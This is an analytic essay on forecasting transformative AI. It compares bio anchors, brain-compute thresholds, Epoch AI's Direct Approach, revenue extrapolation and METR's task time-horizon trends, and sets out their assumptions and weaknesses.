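The last row can't be right as a forecast, since 2025 passed without transformative AI. Either the threshold is well above 10³⁵ FLOP or 60 is the wrong kind of rate for this formula. The title of the source, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests the second explanation. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a level of ability that some system has already reached. If that first system used compute inefficiently, later ones look much more efficient by comparison. A commenter on the post objects that the result depends on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have made up for inefficient algorithms with a great deal of compute. Without these two models, the commenter expects the method to give roughly the same answer as earlier work.

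The catch-up rate is useful for estimating how soon a small company can copy a leading model. When AI reaches a new level of ability depends on how fast the most efficient methods improve, and the lower estimates are the better guide to that.

Even the estimate of 3 mixes several things. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts savings from better data as well as from better algorithms, and calls the term "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer for that reason. Crox lists further weaknesses in the estimate: few data points, a mixture of different tests, and no way to separate algorithms from training data. Some improvements also work only at a certain scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, performs better than older designs in large models but worse in small ones, so the measured gain depends on the size of the models compared.

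Algorithmic progress can also be estimated by adding up the gains from individual inventions. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* draws on a 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues, who examined five refinements to network design, training schedules and the way models split up text. Together these cut the compute needed by a factor of less than 1.5. The post allows another factor of two for refinements that the paper left out, partly because its coverage stops in mid-2023. Such small refinements can't add up to a threefold gain every year, so if that measured rate is right, most of the gain must come from a few larger changes or from data. Large changes arrive irregularly, which is a reason to be wary of extending any of these rates for a decade.

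For a cautious forecast, Crox assumes that software progress is 1.5 times a year, citing critics who think Epoch AI's method overstates it. But Crox thinks the rate may have risen to about 10 times a year with reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

### Objections to the corrected forecast

*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* focuses on reasoning models. It attributes much of the recent speed-up to test-time compute, the computation a model spends on a problem after training. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, while earlier steps in the series increased it about a hundredfold. On this view, progress came from a source that Cotra's model doesn't count, much as Yudkowsky had predicted.

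Alexander accepts that the trend in time horizons steepened around 2024, but thinks the effect is too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. A commenter on the reply adds that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, which limits how far developers can extend it. This seems a fair answer about the size of the effect so far, but the modest size of GPT-5 raises a different problem for the 2032 date. If developers find it cheaper to improve models by other means, training compute may grow more slowly than 3.6 times a year while abilities keep improving, and a formula based on training compute will predict both less accurately.

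The reply also rejects the anchors themselves. Over 90% of the evolution anchor consists of computation by nematode worms, which the author takes as a sign that the whole method had become detached from reality. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. The author isn't reassured, because the fact that two absurd estimates happen to cancel is no reason to trust the method that produced the others.

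Faster growth makes this dispute matter less for the date but doesn't settle it. If the true threshold is a hundred times higher than assumed, the milestone arrives about two years later at growth of 10.7 times a year, and five years later at Cotra's pace after 2025. A wide range of thresholds would now give a date within a few years of 2032, so a plausible date from corrected growth rates is no evidence that 10³⁵ FLOP is the right threshold.

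### The tournament forecasts

Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, did worse than Cotra on the inputs that mattered most. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Three questions came close to Cotra's inputs, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their medians with her figures:

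| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 (her 2022 figure) | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Compute requirement halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

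The superforecasters' growth rates imply that effective compute grows about 2-fold a year, compared with the measured 10.7-fold. The superforecasters' inputs to Cotra's model give a 20% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2050 and a median of about 2090. Their most aggressive inputs move the median only to about 2065.

Some of the difference comes from the questions. The tournament asked about the retail price of chips, but large companies pay only a third to a half of that. It also asked about progress in image classification, the same narrow task that had misled Cotra. The superforecasters' estimate of algorithmic progress, a factor of about 1.5 a year, was still closer to the measured rate than hers.

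Spending is the input that most delays the superforecasters' date. Many of them took the current cost of a large training run and multiplied it by a modest factor. Cotra asked how much a company would pay for a transformative model and worked backwards. The superforecasters made their forecast two years after Cotra's report and for an earlier date, but by 2023 Epoch AI's estimates already showed that their figure for the most expensive run of 2024 was wrong. Cotra's figure of $1 billion was too high, but much closer. Epoch AI puts the training cost of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, at about $400 million.

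The experts' forecasts were closer to Cotra's by about a factor of ten, but produced similar dates in her model. Only their most aggressive inputs gave a better than even chance (51%) of transformative AI by 2050.

Both sets of forecasts gave little weight to growth as fast as the measured rate. Cotra's model put the chance of a date as early as today's median forecasts below 10%. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes, had called the model overconfident because it uses single values instead of ranges for the rates for compute prices and algorithms. A range of 1.3 to 3 times a year for algorithmic progress would have produced dates from 2042 to 2033 on the arithmetic above, even without uncertainty about the brain.

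## Simple threshold models: brain-scale computing, training compute and revenue

Cotra's model uses six anchors, a set of weights and a limit on almost every trend. Simpler forecasts extrapolate one quantity to a threshold. The oldest compare the speed of computers with that of the brain. Epoch AI's Direct Approach uses the compute needed to imitate human writing, and AI Futures Project has tried using AI companies' revenue. None of these forecasts accounts for AI speeding up AI research, so each gives a baseline date directly.

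### Computing power equal to a brain

In the 1970s, few AI researchers thought they lacked computing power. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing, as his student Hans Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). Moravec worked on robot vision, where the computers were plainly too slow, and came to disagree.

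Moravec's evidence was that robots improved whenever their computers did. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) points out that a million instructions a second are enough for a robot to follow a white line, and a hundred million are enough to follow a road. In an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Moravec argued that McCarthy and others had tried to copy only the conscious part of human thought. He said most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second.

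To estimate how much the whole brain needs, he started from the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so scaling up by volume gives 10¹⁴ operations a second. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10¹³. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

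Moravec also made a rough check of his estimate using chess. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about one thirtieth of the computing power estimated for a whole brain, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about one thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, since nobody had measured that fraction.

Moravec's forecast for brain-scale computers hardly changed in the decade after his 1988 book, though commentators usually say that he predicted human-level AI for 2010 and later moved the date to 2040. The two dates refer to different things. In the book, he expected $10 million supercomputers to reach brain scale before 2010 and $1,000 personal computers to follow by 2030. A decade later, his estimate of the computing power required was ten times higher, but prices had fallen faster than he expected, and his date for the $1,000 computer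 was still about 2030. The 2040 date was for a robot that moves freely and has human intellectual abilities.

Moravec's forecast depends as much on the price of hardware as on his estimate of the brain's computing power. He thought nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to produce one artificial person when millions of real people were available. AI research would therefore have to wait for cheap hardware, a wait of twenty years in the 1988 forecast. He did expect robots to be trained on large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, with each robot then receiving a copy of the result. Today's AI companies work in much the same way. They can afford to spend far more than $1,000 on a trained system because it can serve millions of users.

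Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the connections between neurons. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023. His estimate is 200 times Moravec's, but he also assumed that the simple calculations in a neural network would cost at most a hundredth as much as ordinary ones, so the two thresholds differed much less in price than in calculations per second.

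Kurzweil's model contains a feedback loop, but not between AI and AI research. Better computers help engineers design still better ones, and spending on computers also grows, so the growth rate keeps rising. If growth had stayed at the rate his formula gives for 2000, the date would be about 2028, so the acceleration makes it about four years earlier.

Kurzweil called the hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come from studying the brain. In his 2005 book, he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must convince people in conversation that it is human, by 2029. He put the Singularity, a profound transformation of human abilities by machine intelligence, at about 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his calculation, in which the computing hardware made each year would roughly match all human brains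 combined in the early 2030s and exceed them a billionfold by the mid-2040s. AI Impacts finds no clear reason why the transformation should come at the later level rather than the earlier one. It also objects that Kurzweil shows software improving quickly but not that it will be ready when the hardware is.

### How the hardware forecasts turned out

Computers reached Moravec's original threshold early, but this did not lead to human-level AI. In 2004, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10¹³ operations a second. By the end of 2009, two high-end graphics cards in a personal computer could multiply matrices at about the same speed.

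The higher thresholds can be compared with the number of operations that $1,000 of hardware performs over its working life. Epoch AI puts this at about 4 × 10²⁰ for 2023, based on the performance of chips in large training runs. That is enough to run a brain for 46 days at Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second, or for less than six hours at Kurzweil's estimate. Cotra's higher figure for 2025 is enough for 14 months at Moravec's estimate or 53 hours at Kurzweil's. If hardware lasts three years and its price keeps falling at the measured rate, $1,000 will buy enough computing to meet Moravec's threshold between 2027 and 2034, so his date of about 2030 still looks reasonable. Kurzweil's date was 2023, but these figures fall short of his threshold by a factor of hundreds or thousands, because he expected growth in computing per dollar to speed up and it slowed down.

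Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, is often grouped with the other two. AI Futures Project says he has given a 50% chance of human-level AGI by 2028 ever since 2001, and lists him among forecasters who reasoned from the brain's operations per second. In his 2009 post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, however, Legg wrote that his prediction for the previous ten years had been 2025. He also gave a full distribution, in which the most likely year was 2025, the average was 2028, and the 90% range ran from 2018 to 2036. Carl Shulman objected in the comments that such a narrow range required an explanation of why other experts disagreed. Legg later gave 2028 as his 50% date and 2050 as his 90% date, a much longer tail than in 2009.

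By 2009 Legg no longer relied on a hardware threshold. He thought computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and the main question was how to find the right algorithms. More computing power would still help researchers search for algorithms and make up for inefficient ones. He was optimistic largely because neuroscience seemed to show that the brain uses learning methods similar to those computer scientists had developed. He guessed that within about ten years machine learning would produce something able to play the role of the cortex.

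*Halloween nightmare scenario early 2020s* (2009) reports his worry that so much spare hardware could make superintelligence appear suddenly. Researchers might develop nearly human-level algorithms on one generation of supercomputers and then run them on machines a thousand times faster. A hardware trend would then be of little use for predicting the date, which would depend on when someone found the algorithms.

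Legg still sees a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. "Minimal AGI" means an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI three to six years later. Full AGI covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories.

AI Futures Project thinks the brain-based method has a surprisingly good track record. Its dates look good compared with what most people expected around 2000, but less of that success is due to the method itself. Computing power passed Moravec's original threshold without human-level AI arriving, Kurzweil missed his hardware date, and Legg had stopped treating hardware as the main obstacle.

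### The Direct Approach

Moravec's threshold describes how fast a finished system has to run, but not how much computing it takes to train one. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly as many as a human brain performs in a century by Moravec's estimate, and the model was far from human-level. Cotra estimated the computing needed for training from biology. In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed estimating it from how language models improve with scale.

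A model that writes scientific papers experts cannot tell from real ones could do much of a scientist's work, however it works internally. The compute needed to train such a model should therefore be enough for transformative AI. Other methods may need less compute, so this estimate is an upper bound.

The calculation starts with a scaling law, a formula for how accurately language models predict text. Developers train these models to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the average prediction error L depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

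L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the error that no model can remove, because human writing is never fully predictable. Epoch AI's central values for the other constants are A = 306, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

The difference L − E measures how far the model's predictions are from the actual patterns of human writing. It also determines how quickly a judge can spot the model. An ideal judge gains roughly L − E units of evidence per token, where one unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Going from even odds to 90% certainty takes 2.2 units. If human judges need s times as much text as an ideal one, the model can write about

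K = 2.2 · s / (L − E)

tokens before they catch it. The 90% is only an example, since Epoch AI asks just that judges tell the texts apart "reliably".

The forecaster chooses K, works out how small L − E has to be, and uses the scaling law to find the training run that reaches that value with the least compute. Epoch AI used the length of a scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens, as its reference point and gave K an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000. The geometric midpoint of that range is about 21,000, or nearly four papers. The median for s is 53, with roughly a one in seven chance that s is below 10 and the same chance that it is above 290. Both ranges come from polls of Epoch AI's staff.

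The table shows what these inputs imply with the 90% standard and every other input at its central value. The figures are calculated from the published inputs and are not Epoch AI's own output. The dates start from the $61 million training run that Epoch AI assumed for 2023 and assume that effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, the measured rate from the previous section.

| Length of text that must pass as human (tokens) | Training compute with 2023 algorithms (FLOP) | Year reached |
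|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 2025 |
| 5,600 | 2 × 10³⁰ | 2028 |
| 21,000 | 10³⁴ | 2031 |
| 222,000 | 5 × 10⁴⁰ | 2038 |

The required compute rises steeply with the length of the text. Under the scaling law, halving L − E takes about 90 times as much compute, and text ten times as long requires about three million times as much. Uncertainty about s alone widens the range of compute estimates by nearly ten orders of magnitude. The central case requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ tokens of training text, or some 260 million for every person alive. Nobody has that much text, so a developer would have to find methods that learn from less.

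### Epoch AI's interactive model

Epoch AI used an interactive model, last updated in early 2024, to estimate when the requirement will be met. The model projects effective compute from trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms. In each simulated run, transformative AI arrives when effective compute exceeds the requirement, and many runs with different inputs give a distribution of dates.

The model first raises the estimated requirement somewhat, because training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI. Then, because the estimate is an upper bound and likely to be too high, the model cuts the number of orders of magnitude between it and 10²⁵ FLOP by two sevenths. This second step lowers the central case in the table from 10³⁴ to about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP and moves its date from 2031 to 2029.

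The model's own median is also 2029. It gives a 10% chance by 2025, 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100, with the 90th percentile at 2084. The tail is long partly because the model caps spending, as Cotra's does. In this model the cap is a share of world output, typically about 0.14%, or roughly $165 billion. Spending that triples every year from $61 million reaches the cap around 2030.

Epoch AI calls its inputs for the requirement speculative and says s may be the most subjective, because there is little data on how quickly trained people can spot machine-written text. It also warns that the scaling law comes from internet text, while the task is scientific writing. The output is not Epoch AI's overall view of when transformative AI will arrive, and it adds that models which only extend trends can make very late dates look more likely than they are.

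Several inputs are now out of date. The rate of algorithmic progress came from computer vision, at about 2.5 times a year, and the published specification typically cuts it to about 1.8 to allow for differences between fields. The measured rate for language models is about 3. The spending projection has been more accurate, with the model's central path reaching a training run of about $540 million in 2025, compared with about $400 million for GPT-4.5. Developers have also trained models well beyond 10²⁵ FLOP without producing transformative AI, so repeating the first adjustment today would raise the requirement. Just removing the 10% of cases in which transformative AI had arrived by 2025 moves the median to about 2030.

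A median near 2030 is therefore a fair summary of the model, but its inputs are too uncertain for the exact year to mean much. The same scaling law gives a date in the late 2030s if transformative AI must be able to sustain book-length work without being detected as AI.

### Revenue

AI Futures Project also mentions a method that does without any estimate of intelligence or compute. It extends the revenue of frontier AI companies until it makes up most of the world economy. In December 2025, the group put that revenue at about $20 billion, growing 4.1 times a year. At that pace it reaches $100 trillion after

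ln(100,000 / 20) / ln(4.1) ≈ 6 years

or around the end of 2031, with both amounts in billions of dollars.

The starting figure is already out of date. In August 2026, The Business Times reported annualized revenue above $40 billion for OpenAI, and Reuters, citing one source, reported more than $65 billion for Anthropic. These figures are unaudited, and multiplying a good month's revenue by twelve can overstate a year's sales. If accurate, they total about $105 billion, more than twice what the trend predicted for that month. Repeating the calculation from $105 billion gives $100 trillion in about mid-2031, only half a year earlier than the original estimate.

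The growth rate matters much more. The date moves to late 2032 if revenue only triples each year, and to mid-2036 if it doubles. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project has said he would treat growth of fourfold or more in 2026 as evidence that AGI will arrive earlier, and growth of twofold or less as evidence that it will arrive later.

The case for a threshold near the size of the world economy is that AI could in principle do almost any kind of work. Earlier technology booms levelled off once they had taken over their part of the economy, but AI might keep growing. The group gives the method some weight, but warns that revenue trends change often and that nobody knows how much revenue would correspond to AGI.

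The $100 trillion threshold is probably too high. World output in 2023 was about $117 trillion on Epoch AI's figures, so AI companies probably couldn't take in $100 trillion a year without systems that do most paid work. But such systems could exist long before revenue reaches that level, because customers need time to adopt them and competition could push their price so low that AI does an enormous amount of work for modest revenue. A $10 trillion threshold gives a date of late 2029, and a $1 trillion threshold gives spring 2028. The 2031 date is therefore better read as a late estimate for AGI, provided that revenue keeps growing fourfold a year.

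### When the threshold is wrong

The next table shows how much later each milestone would arrive if its threshold were ten or a thousand times too low. The figures are simple calculations, which for the Direct Approach use measured growth, with and without rising spending.

| Forecast | Yearly growth | Ten times too low | A thousand times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, at the late-1990s pace | 2-fold | 3 years | 10 years |
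| Moravec, at the measured pace | 1.35- to 1.6-fold | 5–8 years | 15–23 years |
| Kurzweil | 2.2-fold in 2023, then faster | 3 years | 8–9 years |
| Direct Approach | 10.7-fold | 1 year | 3 years |
| Direct Approach, after spending stops growing | 4.4-fold | 1.6 years | 5 years |
| Revenue | 4.1-fold | 1.6 years | 5 years |

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that being wrong by orders of magnitude about the brain's computing power would shift his date by relatively few years. That is true only while computing keeps getting cheaper quickly. At the actual pace, a tenfold error in Moravec's threshold shifts the date by about twice as many years as it would have at the pace of the late 1990s.

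The size of a plausible error also differs between forecasts. For revenue, a threshold a thousand times higher would be many times the present world economy, so the case in the last column could only arise after explosive economic growth. In the Direct Approach, a thousandfold error is small, because getting the necessary length of text wrong by a factor of ten changes the compute by six and a half orders of magnitude. That shifts the forecast date by more than six years at the measured pace, or by about ten if spending has stopped growing.

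A threshold model can also fail by leaving out other things AI needs. When computers reached Moravec's threshold of 10¹³ operations a second in 2004, raising it to 10¹⁴ would have moved his predicted date a few years later, but AI still lacked learning algorithms and the budgets to train with them. His trend in computing prices could not be used to predict when either would arrive.

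## Extending the task-length trend to month-long tasks

Time horizons measure an AI system's ability more directly than computing power or revenue do. METR found roughly exponential growth in the time horizons of models released since 2019, and extending that trend to month-long tasks gives another baseline date.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks in their 2025 paper. Sixty-six are single steps that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four files. Another 97, nearly all from a METR collection called HCAST, take from 1 minute to 30 hours. The remaining seven are machine-learning research problems that take 8 hours each. A typical one-hour task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another. One eight-hour task is to speed up software for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

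METR timed skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, on most of the tasks, and estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks that had no timings. The professionals made more than 800 attempts and worked 2,529 hours in total. A timed task's length is the geometric mean of its successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. Failed attempts don't count, and nearly half of the attempts at the longer tasks failed, so a task that most people fail can still get a fairly short time.

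An AI agent then attempts each task about eight times. The agent is a model combined with software that lets it run commands and see the results. Every run counts as either a success or a failure, and where a task has a graded score, the pass mark represents human performance. The researchers fit one curve to each agent's results:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when its input is zero. Each agent has its own fitted values of h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer.

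The roughly fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons implies a β of about 0.86 with natural logarithms. At that value, an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon would succeed on 90% of five-minute tasks, 65% of half-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks.

These percentages are averages over tasks of very different difficulty. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

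A long task has to be one coherent piece of work. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A month-long task is a project in which later steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

### From 2019 to a date in 2029

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and OpenAI's o3 reached 110 minutes in April 2025. Those two endpoints alone imply 11.7 doublings in just over six years, or one every 193 days. The line fitted to all the models gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.

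The target task length is one month, or 167 working hours, for two reasons. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued that an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people who are given a month for a task would be better than humans at writing large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. A month is also roughly when a new employee starts to be useful, so an AI that can do month-long tasks might be able to learn the background of a job the same way. The target covers only software and research tasks, so it is narrower than Ngo's standard.

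With h₀ for the horizon at date t₀ and D for the doubling time, the earlier formula for the arrival date becomes

T = t₀ + D · log₂(167 / h₀)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour. Reaching 167 hours from there requires 7.4 doublings, which would take 4.2 years at 207 days each, until spring 2029. The paper's central estimate, from the fitted line, is mid-2029.

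The paper's 80% range for month-long tasks begins in mid-2028. The range ends in mid-2031 according to the introduction, but in mid-2030 according to the discussion section. Mid-2030 is probably the intended end, because the paper also describes the range as about two years wide. If progress continues at the pace of 2024 and 2025, the date moves to around 2027, possibly late 2026. The researchers had low confidence in this faster trend, which rested on seven models, although o3 was already well above the long-run trend line.

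The range allows for chance differences in the tasks, models and runs, for errors in the human times, and for a few statistical choices. It leaves out any future change in the trend and the possibility that progress on these tasks doesn't carry over to real work. Kwa and colleagues say most of their uncertainty comes from these two omitted factors. They think training models to act as agents could speed up the trend and limits on compute growth could slow it.

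### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a new version of its measurements, Time Horizon 1.1. It has 228 tasks, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR remeasured 14 models with it. The table gives the doubling times on the old and new tasks, with 95% intervals where METR published them.

| Models released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
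|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figure for the original tasks is 196 days instead of 207 because METR had added the models released later in 2025. The long-run figure for the new version uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest.

Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper by lowering its start and raising its end. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. That is a reason to be careful with the 89-day figure in particular, which is based on few models over a short period.

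Some of the recent acceleration may come from measuring task difficulty in human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. It finds that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of less than four minutes on the new tasks, so any trend that starts with it includes this easier range.

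The easy stretch doesn't explain all of the acceleration, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it in February 2025, at 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes that November, a doubling every 113 days. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but this pace is much closer to a doubling every 89 days than to one every 196.

METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, after publishing these doubling times. According to its note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, the fix lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Lowering the newest models' horizons by 20% would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by only about five days.

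### Dates from the 2026 models

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. A one-month horizon is 3.8 doublings from 12 hours. The dates below are calculated from the three doubling times in Time Horizon 1.1 and both ends of the interval.

| Doubling time | Starting from 5.3 hours | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 66 hours |
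|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | April 2027 | January 2027 | June 2026 |
| 131 days | November 2027 | June 2027 | July 2026 |
| 196 days | October 2028 | February 2028 | October 2026 |

Starting from 12 hours, even the slowest pace gives a date more than a year before the 2025 paper's estimate of mid-2029. The old trend, continued from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would have reached only about 3.2 hours by February 2026. At 12 hours, Opus 4.6 was nearly two doublings ahead, which would take 13 months at the old pace.

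Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By March she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reports a later, more modest estimate, a chart by 80,000 Hours founder Benjamin Todd that puts the best available models at 30 to 40 hours in late 2026. Todd inferred this from Anthropic's internal index of model capability rather than measuring it directly.

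If Todd's figure is a 50% horizon, it fits the slower rows of the table best. Starting from 12 hours in February, a doubling time of 89 days gives about 110 hours by late November, 131 days gives about 55, and 196 days gives about 33. In that case, January 2027 looks too early, and mid-2027 to early 2028 looks more likely. The evidence for this is weak because the starting value of 12 hours is very uncertain.

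An 80% horizon is a stricter test and gives a later date. Its practical advantage is that it falls at shorter task lengths, where METR has more tasks. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at four hours. Reaching one month, or 167 working hours, would take 5.4 doublings. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that METR's 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, an 80% horizon of one month arrives in early 2028. With the 204-day doubling time that the 2025 paper found for the 80% horizon over the longer period, it arrives in spring 2029. A starting value nearer three hours would delay these dates only to spring 2028 and mid-2029.

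Naam's comparison of the index-based estimates with OpenAI's own tasks implies that the best models had an 80% horizon of about nine hours by October 2026. Restarting the projection from that figure gives spring 2028 at the faster pace and early 2029 at the slower one, nearly the same dates as before.

### Horizons above 16 hours

When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it put a notice on its page saying that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating an agent's time horizon requires both tasks that it mostly completes and longer tasks that it mostly fails. Once an agent succeeds at most of the longest tasks, its success curve crosses 50% near or beyond the end of the data, and small changes in the results change the estimate a lot.

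Suppose, for simplicity, that all 31 long tasks take people eight hours and that β is 0.86, as before. An agent with a 16-hour horizon should complete about 20 of them, and an agent with a 32-hour horizon about 24. Doubling the horizon, which takes between three and six and a half months in the forecasts above, therefore adds only about four completed tasks. Chance variation in which tasks METR included could easily change the count by nearly as much.

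The human times for long tasks are also weak, because METR measured them for only five of the 31 tasks and used estimates for the rest. This matters partly because the graph is so influential. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people share it widely to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, and AI Futures Project called the benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

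METR largely accepts the criticism of individual measurements. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded task set as nearly saturated and says the method needs longer tasks. Adding tasks did reduce the uncertainty. The upper bound for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimated horizon on the original set and 2.3 times on the larger one. METR defends the trend by arguing that its slope is more reliable than any single point on it. If the tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, and the line moves up without getting steeper.

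That is a good defence against errors that affect all models alike, but errors in the estimated times for the longest tasks mostly affect newer models. GPT-4 failed nearly all of those tasks, so their estimated times have little effect on its horizon, but they largely determine the horizon of Opus 4.6. If people could do the long tasks in half the estimated time, the newest horizons would be about double their true length while the older ones would still be about right, and the trend would look faster than it is.

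The 2025 paper contains an example of this kind of distortion. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems for which people had estimated how long a human would take. They got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. They found that the estimates were too low for the easiest problems, which made the weaker models' horizons too short and the trend too steep. The long tasks could distort the METR trend much less, or in the opposite direction, but nobody can rule out a distortion while most of those tasks' times are guesses.

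METR extended its tests in November 2026. The full title of its update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that the new tasks include some that would take people far longer than the original ones and some that are more open-ended. Some abilities have continued to grow exponentially, but models are weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding. When METR had models design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

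These results support continued growth on tasks that a computer can check. They support it less for month-long projects, because those usually involve deciding what to do next without an automatic check.

### Test tasks and real work

Even a perfectly measured horizon depends on whose working time METR uses. The people it times are skilled but new to the task, like freelancers or recent hires. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers of METR's own software to fix the same problems. AI agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times.

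If the same ratio holds for large projects, a one-month horizon corresponds to 9 to 33 hours of work by a maintainer who knows the software well. Reaching a month of a maintainer's work would take another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings of the horizon, or 10 to 18 months at 131 days per doubling. The ratio comes from a small set of METR's internal tasks, so it is a rough guide at best.

The test tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The researchers rated the longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. A constant disadvantage delays the date by a fixed number of doublings. The problem would be much more serious if the disadvantage kept growing, because agents could then complete month-long test tasks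 while the length of real work they could handle lagged further and further behind.

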